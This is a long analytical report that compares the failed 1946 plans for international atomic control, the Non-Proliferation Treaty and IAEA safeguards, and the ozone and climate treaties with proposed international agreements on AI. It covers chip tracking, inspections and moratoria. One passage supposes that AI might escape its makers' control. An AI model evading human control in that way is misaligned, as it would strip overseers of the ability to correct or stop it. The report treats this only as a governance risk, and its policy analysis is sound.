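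Even with stolen knowledge, the Soviet Union had to find uranium ore and build reactors and factories, and one historian thinks it spent more on its bomb than the United States had spent on its own. British scientists had worked on the American bomb, yet Britain took nearly six years to test one of its own, from authorisation in January 1947 to the test in October 1952. This suggests that money and industrial effort affected the pace at least as much as knowing the design did.

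### The Acheson–Lilienthal plan

In January 1946 Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study international control. The committee appointed five consultants, with David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, as chairman. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the most influential member. After about seven weeks' work, the consultants presented their plan in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946).

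The consultants thought a ban policed by inspectors would fail, because countries would keep their atomic programmes and only promise to use them peacefully. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, to do the dangerous work. It would own the uranium mines, the refineries and the plants that made material suitable for bombs, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries could run their own power stations with fuel from the authority. Anyone else who operated a dangerous plant would break the rules, whatever the purpose, so inspectors would not have to judge intentions.

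The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would have them all if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil. Plan A's idea of building data centres abroad as hostages is similar, but the 1946 plan aimed to balance the plants between countries rather than provide a means of destroying them.

The plan also relied on a technical safeguard, "denatured" fuel that the authority would supply and bomb-makers supposedly could not use. Denaturing of this kind is impossible, and people questioned it almost immediately. The Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a press statement issued twelve days after the plan was published, describes a meeting of Manhattan Project scientists to examine how much protection denaturing gave.

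Under the plan, the United States would share its knowledge in stages, ending with how to build a bomb. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just to discuss the plan could save a well-equipped rival up to a year. The plan did not specify when the United States would stop making bombs, and it did not rely on swift punishment. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes it as depending on openness and cooperation between the two powers.

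### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report, so he changed it. He left more of the mining and refining to private companies, made a survey of uranium supplies one of the first steps, and made punishment for violations central to the plan.

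In his speech of 14 June 1946, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces, Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators. The Soviet Union could veto action by the UN Security Council, and Baruch wanted no veto on atomic matters because a violation would leave little time for debate. A government that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

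Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union five days later with a plan that began with disarmament. Every country would have to destroy its atomic bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants | International authority | International authority | National governments |
| Early steps | Sharing of basic information | Survey of uranium supplies | Destruction of all bombs |
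| When the United States stops making bombs | At a later stage, with no date | When controls and punishments are working | When the treaty takes effect |
| Who punishes violators | Left open | The United Nations, with no veto | Each country, under its own laws |

In the autumn the Soviet position shifted slightly. A Soviet scientific adviser had warned that the government appeared to oppose any kind of verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, within the Security Council system. The Soviet Union could still have used its veto there to block any action against itself. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* discusses the related cables.

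On 31 December 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals, with ten members in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, so the abstentions were enough to stop it. Talks continued into 1948, but the official history in OSTI's *international control* describes the plan as a "dead letter" by early 1947.

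### Who goes first, and who inspects

The United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted a world without atomic bombs, but they disagreed about the order of the steps. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium and its facilities while the United States kept its bombs and could go on making more. The United States could then have walked out having lost little and learned a great deal, which Zaidi and Dafoe call a hidden American veto.

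Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, made the same point at the time. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States had decided whether to continue. A survey could also have given American bombers the list of targets they lacked.

Gromyko's proposed sequence had the opposite fault. The United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could confirm that the Soviet Union was not building its own, and the Soviet army would still have been the strongest in Europe.

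Inspection made the problem worse. American officials needed enough access to be sure there was no secret bomb project. Soviet officials could allow only access that did not endanger their security or their hold on the country. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any inspection scheme that would have met both conditions.

Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, which mattered less. Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they liked, including by war, whatever the Security Council decided. Similarly, the founders' veto in the MIRI draft for AI does not stop other members from acting against a project to build superintelligence.

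### Why control failed

One explanation for the failure is that neither side intended to reach an agreement. Stalin started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, well before Baruch presented the American plan, and Gromyko wrote forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the American administration had also lost any hope of agreement and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. The evidence about Stalin is strong, though Gromyko's remark is a recollection. The explanation fits Baruch's team better than it fits Acheson's consultants, who spent weeks on a plan they thought could work.

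A second explanation is that Baruch and the confusion of American policy were to blame. Republicans tended to side with the armed forces against international control, and scientists who favoured it put much of their effort into a separate fight over who should run atomic energy at home. Baruch's terms probably made it easier for the Soviet Union to justify refusing. But Acheson's committee would also have let the United States keep its bombs until late in the process, so a more tactful negotiator would have faced the same objection.

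Other writers emphasise Soviet suspicion. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. In *Cold War to Code War*, the campaign group ControlAI draws the broader lesson that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would benefit humanity. That is true, but it does not explain why the same governments later accepted other limits.

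Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan had more than enough reasons to fail, and that better policymaking would probably not have saved it. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as a Soviet Union content with second place, or two roughly equal powers that could make the same concessions at the same time. Their explanation is more convincing than bad faith alone because it also accounts for the bad faith. Leaders who could see no safe order of steps had little reason to negotiate sincerely. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that this is a single case, and that much less is known about Soviet decisions than American ones.

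The proposal for international control got surprisingly far. Within a year of Hiroshima, the United States, then the only country with the bomb, had made it official policy to give the bomb up under certain conditions. Radical proposals can win wide support after a shock, but support for this one was shallow. Officials changed their minds as they reassessed Soviet flexibility and American progress, and many saw no urgency because they expected the American monopoly to last.

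### What carries over to AI

The American atomic monopoly is evidence against the belief that a technological lead automatically brings control. The United States alone had a weapon that had just destroyed two cities, but it could not make the Soviet Union accept inspectors. American officials also overestimated how long the monopoly would last, and a government that plans to use its AI lead to work on safety could make the same mistake.

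Supporters of an AI lead can answer that the atomic bomb is a poor model for AI. In 1947 the United States had 13 bombs because each one needed material that took months to produce. A company can run as many copies of a finished AI system as its chips allow, so the leader might go from one system to an overwhelming force very quickly. Zaidi and Dafoe add that extra nuclear weapons gain a country little once it can reliably retaliate, while there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. If that is right, an AI lead could be more decisive than the atomic one, and it would also be harder for either side to give up.

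Easy copying also helps thieves. The Soviet Union still needed years of construction after Fuchs handed over his information, whereas someone who steals model weights has a finished system.

International ownership looks harder for AI than it did for atomic energy. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) describes nuclear energy as a well-defined set of techniques using specific materials found only in some places. In 1946 governments owned the few atomic plants, and nobody yet depended on atomic power. Private companies own most AI, and people already use it throughout the economy, so an authority on the 1946 model would have to take over the most advanced part of a large industry. Emery-Xu and colleagues have nevertheless revived the idea of international ownership for AI, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*.

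AI might also escape its makers' control, whereas an American bomb was never going to act against the United States on its own. Two governments that both fear losing control of AI therefore have a reason that Truman and Stalin lacked to stop their own projects as well as each other's. But this danger is harder to see than the bomb's. Everyone knew what had happened at Hiroshima, and governments still failed to reach an agreement. Plans that count on an AI accident to bring governments together should account for the chance that it will frighten them without making them trust each other.

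The order of steps may be easier to settle now. Inspectors in 1946 would have had to search a closed country for ore and hidden factories, while most AI chips are in data centres whose locations are known. American and Chinese developers are also only months apart, which is closer to the equal strength that Zaidi and Dafoe think might have made a deal possible. Anthropic expects talks with China to go best when the United States is far ahead, but in 1946 the American monopoly on the atomic bomb made American officials reluctant to give anything up and Soviet officials afraid that an agreement would leave them permanently behind.

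## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and nuclear inspections

Governments failed to put atomic energy under international control in 1946 and settled two decades later for a more modest agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Under the treaty, five countries could keep their nuclear weapons and all other members promised never to acquire any. Nearly every country has joined. Most AI agreements would depend on the ideas that states will forgo a powerful technology and that inspectors can check whether they have. The NPT is the longest trial of both ideas so far.

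### An unequal bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other members accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. In return, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the nuclear powers promise to share civilian nuclear technology and pursue disarmament. Members may not export nuclear material to a country without nuclear weapons unless the IAEA safeguards the material there.

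Many governments could accept these terms because a superpower already protected them. West Germany and Japan had the industry to build a bomb but relied on American security guarantees. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted few nuclear states, partly to preserve their own position. They submitted identical drafts of the treaty in 1967 and pressed their allies to sign. Governments also feared that their neighbours would get the bomb, so a country that gave up the option of building one gained considerable security if its rival did the same under inspection.

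Some countries worried that inspections would handicap their nuclear industries. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), the nuclear powers eased this concern by volunteering to have their own commercial plants inspected.

In 1963 President Kennedy said that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do: the five powers recognised by the treaty; India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined it; and North Korea, which left it. More than 30 countries have at some point explored acquiring them. Kennedy was warning of what could happen if diplomacy failed, so the difference between his figure and today's doesn't measure what the treaty achieved.

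### How inspectors check

The IAEA's inspection measures, known as safeguards, focus on uranium and plutonium. Getting enough of either in a usable form is the hardest step in making a bomb, and the plants that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material.

Each government first declares its nuclear facilities, their layout, and how much nuclear material they hold. Even a false declaration can help inspectors, because the more detail it contains, the easier it is to disprove. Plant operators keep accounts of the material that arrives, leaves and remains. Inspectors compare these accounts with their own counts, weights and radiation readings, and send samples to laboratories.

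Between visits, the IAEA relies on its own cameras and seals that show tampering. If nobody has opened a container since the last inspection, the previous measurement is still valid. Inspectors return every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, and make some visits at random. When figures don't match, they ask for an explanation and may recount. The IAEA reports serious cases to the UN Security Council, but other governments decide what to do about them. Its verification budget for 2022 was about $150 million.

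### An example: eight kilograms of plutonium

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the amount of material from which somebody might be able to make one bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. The agency also estimates how long it would take to turn material into the metal parts of a bomb: one to three weeks for plutonium oxide, one to three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that inspectors should detect a theft in roughly that time.

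Suppose a store holds 100 cans, each with 2 kilograms of plutonium as oxide. A government that wants to divert 8 kilograms could empty four cans or take a little from many. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA wants at least a 90 per cent chance of detecting the diversion. The table shows how many randomly chosen cans inspectors would have to check, assuming their instruments always detect a shortfall of the size given.

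| Amount taken from each affected can | Cans affected | Shortfall per can | Cans to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kg | 4 | 100% | 44 |
| 400 g | 20 | 20% | 10 |
| 80 g | 100 | 4% | 1 |

If four of 100 cans are empty and inspectors check *n* cans, the chance of missing all four is about (1 − *n*/100)⁴, which falls below 10 per cent at 44 cans. Detecting small thefts from each of many cans takes fewer checks but much better instruments. Inspectors therefore make quick, rough measurements of many containers and precise measurements of a few.

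Inspectors would visit a store like this about once a month. A government that emptied four cans the day after a visit could make the bomb's metal parts before the next visit, although it would still have to assemble the bomb. Cameras, seals and random visits reduce this risk. Critics think a bomb needs only a half to an eighth of the material the IAEA assumes. If half were enough, a government would need to empty only two cans, and inspectors would have to check 69 cans.

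### Chips compared with nuclear material

The closest counterpart to material accounting is a register that tracks every AI chip from the factory to its owner. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that investigators could identify the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips made so far. They could probably trace many of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. The AI Futures Project is more optimistic, estimating that governments could find 98.5 per cent of chips, which would leave about 300,000 of the 20.2 million unfound.

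Chips are in some ways easier to account for than nuclear material. They are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, whereas much nuclear material is powder or liquid that inspectors can measure only approximately. Fewer companies make advanced chips than handle uranium. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips from production instead of searching for secret data centres, because about 500 existing data centres already have enough power to run a useful number of chips in secret.

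A significant quantity of chips would be the number that could train a dangerous model before inspectors returned. In the example based on the MIRI draft, 1,000 H100s needed 35 days to repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run, so monthly visits would be about right. The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics, but the number of chips needed to train a given model falls as algorithms improve, so negotiators would have to keep revising the figure. If the computation needed falls by two-thirds each year, a training run that needs 1,000 chips now will need about 333 after one year and 37 after three.

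| | Nuclear material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Amount that matters | Roughly fixed | Falls as algorithms improve |
| Accounting | Weights, radiation readings and samples | Serial numbers and sales records |
| Traces a secret site leaves | Radiation and stray particles | Heat and power use, but no radiation |
| What inspectors must establish | That the material is still there | That the chips are there, and what they computed |
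| What a thief gains | Material that still has to become a bomb | With a finished model's weights, a working system that can be copied |

Inspectors have no nuclear precedent for checking what a chip has computed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes using six largely independent kinds of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Governments could start on the last three fairly soon. The technical methods can probably be circumvented until engineers do much more work on them, and many of the devices do not yet exist.

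### Iraq and South Africa

The original safeguards covered only the facilities that governments declared. Iraq pursued a bomb in secret, partly in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited, and nearly succeeded. Other countries learned how far it had got only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Baker finds that negotiators had left this gap because they expected intelligence agencies to report secret plants, thought most countries could not build a complete nuclear fuel industry, and doubted that governments would let inspectors go wherever they wanted.

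After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program, the IAEA began using powers it already had, such as testing surfaces for stray nuclear particles. In 1997 it adopted the Additional Protocol, under which inspectors can visit almost any location in a country, usually with 24 hours' notice. Each country must accept the protocol separately. By 2021, 132 countries had it in force alongside the standard agreement, but the IAEA was still working out whether 60 of them had undeclared material or activities.

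Baker knows of no major failure under the protocol, though it has had few serious tests. Inspectors still rely on spies and satellites to find out where to look. An AI treaty that allowed inspections only of registered data centres would repeat the mistake of the original safeguards, which is why the MIRI draft includes challenge inspections.

South Africa is the only country to have given up nuclear weapons that it built itself. It built six bombs outside the treaty, dismantled them, joined the treaty in 1991 and revealed the programme in 1993. Inspectors used its production records to check how much bomb-grade uranium it had made, which they could do because the government wanted them to succeed. By the time it disarmed, Cuban troops were leaving Angola, and the Cold War and white minority rule were ending, so the bombs had lost much of their purpose. The treaty gave South Africa a way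 to prove that it had disarmed, but was probably not the main reason it did.

### North Korea and Iran

Inspectors' first visits to North Korea, in 1992, showed that the country had processed more plutonium than it had declared. A deal with the United States in 1994 froze the known plutonium programme but later collapsed. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty requires only three months' notice of withdrawal and sets no penalties for violations. Other governments had more than ten years' warning but could not agree on an effective response.

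Iran never left the treaty. Under a 2015 agreement with six powers, it limited its uranium enrichment, applied the Additional Protocol and submitted its nuclear purchases for approval. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018. Iran then expanded its enrichment and, in 2021, stopped applying the protocol, though inspectors kept access to its main declared sites.

On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day. The United States joined later. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The war that began in February 2026 brought further strikes on nuclear facilities.

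The 2025 strikes on Iran destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating there. Inspectors have not returned to any of the bombed sites, and Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in the quarter before November 2026. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling. Iran's ambassador to the agency replied that blaming Iran for the interruption confuses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV.

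Iran has a legal duty to admit inspectors, but the attacks gave it a reason not to. Plans to enforce an AI treaty with air strikes face the same trade-off. Bombs can destroy a data centre, but afterwards the attacker may know less about where the chips and model weights have gone.

### The treaty's effect, and that of alliances and threats

No country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards, and only North Korea has withdrawn, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. This record is weaker evidence for the treaty's effect than it seems, because countries that want a bomb can choose not to join. If 90 out of 100 countries didn't want a bomb and joined, while the ten that wanted one stayed out, the treaty would have a perfect record among its members without having changed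 any country's behaviour.

Statisticians try to correct for this by comparing countries with similar rivals, industries and allies, but their results disagree. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* discusses 13 such studies and asks whether the question is "fundamentally unidentified", meaning that the available data cannot separate the treaty's effect from everything else. There are few cases of proliferation to compare, and the superpowers were offering guarantees and making threats during the same decades.

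Baker cites a count of seven countries that pursued nuclear weapons while party to the treaty: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. Military defeat ended Iraq's programme, and an Israeli air strike destroyed the Syrian reactor. South Korea gave in to American pressure in the 1970s, and Libya gave up its programme in a deal with the United States and Britain. In these four cases, other governments used force, threats or incentives that the treaty did not provide.

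The treaty may still have made those measures easier to justify, because it made a neighbour's bomb programme a violation of international law. Its defenders also argue that inspections make it clearer what rivals are doing, which makes cheating riskier. Inspections probably matter most for countries that would rather not build a bomb but would if they suspected a neighbour of building one. Alliances and threats seem to have mattered more for governments that were determined to build one.

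### Limits between the superpowers

The nuclear powers did not disarm, but the United States and the Soviet Union limited their arsenals. In 1972 they agreed to cap their missiles. The Soviet government refused inspections, so each side checked the other's compliance by satellite. From 1987 they let each other inspect their missile sites, first for intermediate-range missiles and then for long-range ones. Later treaties also required each side to report where its missiles and bombers were. Both sides mostly complied, although the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile.

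New START, the last of these treaties, expired in February 2026. For the first time in decades, the two countries have no agreed limit on long-range nuclear arms, as Lewis and Stein (2026) discuss in *(Just Like) New START is Over*. President Putin had offered to keep observing the main limits while the two sides negotiated, but President Trump declined and wanted China included.

When Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the result "woefully insufficient" and reports that no negotiations on nuclear limits are under way. The United States and China would therefore have to negotiate any AI deal without a working nuclear agreement to build on.

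### What this record implies for AI

Baker is cautiously optimistic about inspections. He argues that, with enough preparation, checking large training runs would be no harder than problems governments have already managed. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were, and under New START, technicians put soft covers over warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. AI inspectors would need a similar way to check chips without seeing a company's code or data. Baker also recommends starting with a limited system that governments can strengthen quickly after a crisis, as they did with nuclear inspections after Iraq.

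Baker did most of this research as a contractor for OpenAI, and it covers only verification, not whether governments would want an agreement. It is good evidence that secrecy need not rule out inspections, but it also shows that nuclear inspections took decades to develop. Safeguards began with research reactors and spread to all declared facilities during the 1960s, and inspectors gained strong powers to look for hidden facilities only in 1997. Under Plan A, the United States and China would go from a deal in 2029 to working inspections in about six months. They could move faster than nuclear negotiators only if engineers had built and tested the equipment beforehand.

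More than 180 countries have gone without nuclear weapons for over half a century, which is encouraging for a moratorium on AI. But most of them had no nuclear weapons to give up, whereas a moratorium would require the leading countries to stop their own most advanced work. That is closer to disarmament, and South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them all. A moratorium would also need stricter compliance. The treaty has lasted even though four more states acquired nuclear weapons, but if superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI's team believes, a single successful violation would defeat a moratorium.

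The superpower treaties are a better precedent for a coordinated slowdown. They let two rivals keep dangerous weapons under agreed limits, and inspections became stricter as each side gained experience. Missile limits were simpler, though, because a missile that passed inspection did not become more capable by itself. In a slowdown, the permitted AI systems would keep improving, and a company could use them to design better ones without buying new chips.

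The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a weaker precedent than Aschenbrenner suggests for a first mover that wants to stop others, because the United States needed the Soviet Union's help and offered its allies protection and technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar exchange for AI, a "Secure Chips Agreement" based on the treaty, and describes American chip controls since 2022 as the start of such a regime. But the controls offer China nothing in return for restraint. Countries with no realistic chance of leading might accept a guaranteed supply of chips in exchange, but a close rival would be giving up much more.

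Civilian benefits may also be harder to trade for restraint with AI than with nuclear technology. A country can run nuclear power stations on fuel that cannot be used in a bomb without further enrichment. The same AI model may be both useful and dangerous, so a government that shares the benefits may be sharing the capability it wants to restrict.

The IAEA already inspects many privately owned nuclear plants, so private ownership is a smaller difference than it first appears. But those companies sell electricity or fuel, and inspectors can verify their material without learning much that a competitor could use. At an AI company, inspectors would need to check things close to its most valuable secrets, which are its weights and algorithms. The company could also copy a finished model to another site within hours, while IAEA inspectors assume that making a bomb from stolen material takes weeks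 or months.

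## The ozone and climate agreements

Three agreements on the atmosphere called for countries to cut something they were already producing, as limits on AI would, whereas most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty only agreed not to acquire weapons they had never had. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has almost eliminated the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on greenhouse gases for some richer countries, but the United States never joined. Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, but their pledges fall far short of its goals.

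All three had to deal with free riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without sharing its cost. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whichever country emits it. A country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost but receives only a small part of the benefit, so each government would prefer that others make the cuts. The economist William Nordhaus (2015) points out in *Climate Clubs* that generations can free ride too, because people alive now enjoy cheap fossil fuels and leave much of the damage to their descendants.

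### Montreal: trade limits, a fund and substitutes

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, were destroying the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. The Montreal Protocol originally required rich countries to halve their production and use of the main CFCs by 1998. In London in 1990, governments raised the goal to a complete phase-out by 2000, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. The OECD counts this procedure for tightening the limits step by step among the treaty's main innovations.

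Under Article 4 of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, members stopped trading the listed chemicals with countries that had not joined, and later stopped buying products containing them from those countries. A manufacturer therefore could not escape the rules by moving its factory to a non-member country. As more countries joined, staying out also meant losing more suppliers and customers.

Poorer countries received extra time and a Multilateral Fund to help pay for the change. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, including $360 million of new money, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat. The treaty's technical panel had estimated $1.23–1.69 billion, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported during the talks, so the agreed sum is between 41 and 57 per cent of the estimate. Even the higher estimate comes to less than $600 million a year for the whole developing world.

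Giving up CFCs was affordable largely because industry could make substitutes. DuPont, the biggest CFC producer, had opposed regulation for years, but in 1988 it announced that it would stop making them. DuPont and its competitors could profit from the replacements. Some of these replacements, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 members adopted the Kigali Amendment to reduce them too. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all members have met their first targets and that world production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023.

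By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the Montreal Protocol, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had. Countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. The reference article *Montreal Protocol* cites projections that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 level by 2040 over much of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica.

Governments report their own figures, but scientists can check them without any government's permission by measuring the gases, which drift across borders. Even so, verification under this successful treaty has weaknesses. For HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, the measurements and the reports still disagree. In November 2026 members responded only by encouraging countries to share data voluntarily and asking for more analysis. They could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade.

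### Kyoto: binding targets and an open exit

Under Kyoto, 35 countries committed to cutting emissions by an average of 5 per cent from 1990 levels, according to Harstad's lecture notes *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*. China, India and other developing countries had no binding targets. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

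A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, with an extra 30 per cent as a penalty. It could avoid this by leaving, and "there were no penalties for dropping out," Nordhaus said in IIASA's *William Nordhaus a new model for climate treaties* (2014). Canada, which was far from meeting its target, announced its withdrawal in 2011.

Most of the countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol met their targets, partly because industry in the former Soviet bloc had collapsed after 1990. Better inspections would not have solved Kyoto's main problem, which was that too few countries took on targets, not that members cheated.

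### Paris: pledges that each country sets itself

In Paris, negotiators stopped trying to assign limits. Each country writes its own pledge, replaces it every five years and reports on its progress. It faces no penalty for missing its target or choosing an easy one. By 18 November 2026, 167 members had submitted their latest pledges, according to the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text from COP31, the annual climate summit.

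The Paris Agreement aims to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. The UN Environment Programme now considers it unavoidable that warming will exceed 1.5°C, at least temporarily. To return to 1.5°C by 2100 with the smallest possible overshoot, the world would have to cut emissions by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035. Current pledges would cut them by 11 to 15 per cent, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Emissions totalled 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025. Under current pledges, emissions in 2035 would still be 16 billion tonnes too high for the 1.5°C path and 6 billion too high for the 2°C path, according to the UN summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

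The world will warm by about 2.6°C this century if countries keep their pledges, and by 2.8°C under their current policies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). Governments are therefore failing to make even the modest cuts they set for themselves.

The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time on 27 January 2026, and its exit from the underlying UN climate convention is due in 2027 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31*, 2026). It sent no delegation to the annual UN climate summit, COP31, for the second year running (Gelles and Friedman, *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks*, 2026). Democrats, who had just won the congressional elections, attended and promised that the country would return (Volcovici, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*, 2026).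 UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) estimated that the withdrawal would cancel about 0.1°C of progress.

In the draft summit text, negotiators credit the Paris Agreement with real progress, because some projections before 2015 had put warming above 4°C. But they have a reason to praise their agreement. Solar and wind power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts, and cheap clean energy reduces emissions regardless of what governments have pledged. The pledges may have encouraged some of that investment, but the fall in projected warming is not a direct measure of their effect.

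| | Montreal | Kyoto | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | Members together | Members together, for richer countries only | Each country for itself |
| Penalty for staying out | Loss of trade in the listed chemicals | None | None |
| Terms for poorer countries | Extra time and a fund | No binding targets | Own pledges, with promises of aid |
| Result | 99.5 per cent phase-out | United States absent, Canada left | Pledged cuts of 11–15 per cent by 2035, against 45 per cent needed |

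### Why only three states out of ten join

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) models agreements that must be self-enforcing because no world government can make states join or obey. Each state chooses whether to restrain itself. If *z* states do so, each of them receives −*c* + *dz*, and each of the others receives *bz*. The cost of restraint is *c*. Each restraining state adds *d* to the payoff of every state that restrains itself and *b* to the payoff of every state that does not.

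Suppose there are ten states, and each state that restrains itself loses 5 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 2. Then *c* is 5, and *b* and *d* are both 2. A state acting alone would lose 5 and gain 2, so none would act without a treaty.

| States that restrain themselves | Payoff to each of them | Payoff to each other state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 | 30 |
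| 3 | 1 | 6 | 45 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 60 |
| 9 | 13 | 18 | 135 |
| 10 | 15 | – | 150 |

A treaty with three members is stable. If one leaves, the remaining two would get −1 each by continuing, so they stop too, and the state that left gets 0 instead of 1. No outsider gains by joining, because it would get 3 as the fourth member instead of the 6 it gets outside. The other seven states stay out, and the world gets 45 instead of the 150 it would get from full cooperation. In general, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above *c*/*d*, which here is 5/2.

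Each of the three members gets 1 and each of the seven free riders gets 6, so every state would rather be a free rider. The model does not determine which three will give in and join.

The ten states might try to deter free riding by threatening to stop restraining themselves if any one of them does. Barrett finds that such threats are hard to believe in a large group. In the fairest version he considers, a state that cheats must then restrain itself alone for as long as it cheated, while the other nine stop. Each of the nine gets only 2 during that time, but would get 15 if they forgave the cheat and all ten restrained themselves again. They would therefore forgive it, and a state that expects forgiveness has little reason not to cheat. With these numbers, the threat is believable only in a group of three or fewer.

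Barrett gets the same result, a treaty with three members, even when he assumes that every state fully complies with any treaty it joins, because the difficulty is getting states to join. Much of the work on AI agreements concerns verification, which can catch members that cheat but doesn't address countries that never join.

### When nearly everyone joins

Barrett finds that treaties attract the most members when they achieve the least. The next table still uses ten states and a cost of 5, but varies how much each state's restraint benefits every state.

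| Benefit to every state | Stable number of members | Total with the treaty | Total if all ten cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 45 | 150 |
| 4 | 2 | 70 | 350 |

Almost every state joins at 0.6, but full cooperation would be worth only 10. At 4, it would be worth 350, but a third state prefers to let the other two do the work.

Montreal seems to contradict this, since it has both full membership and great benefits. Osmani and Tol note that the standard model can't explain treaties with so many members. Barrett answers that the rich countries hardly had a free-riding problem. Banning CFCs was worth so much more than it cost that each industrial country would have wanted a ban even if no other country adopted one. In the example, this is like a benefit of 6 for a cost of 5. The treaty mainly had to win over poorer countries and stop factories from moving to countries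 outside it, and it used the fund and trade limits for this.

Penalties can also make joining the better choice for a state that would otherwise lose by restraining itself. In the original example, an outsider that joins gives up 5 and gets back 2 from its own restraint, so it loses 3. If members can impose a penalty greater than 3 on every outsider, all ten states will join.

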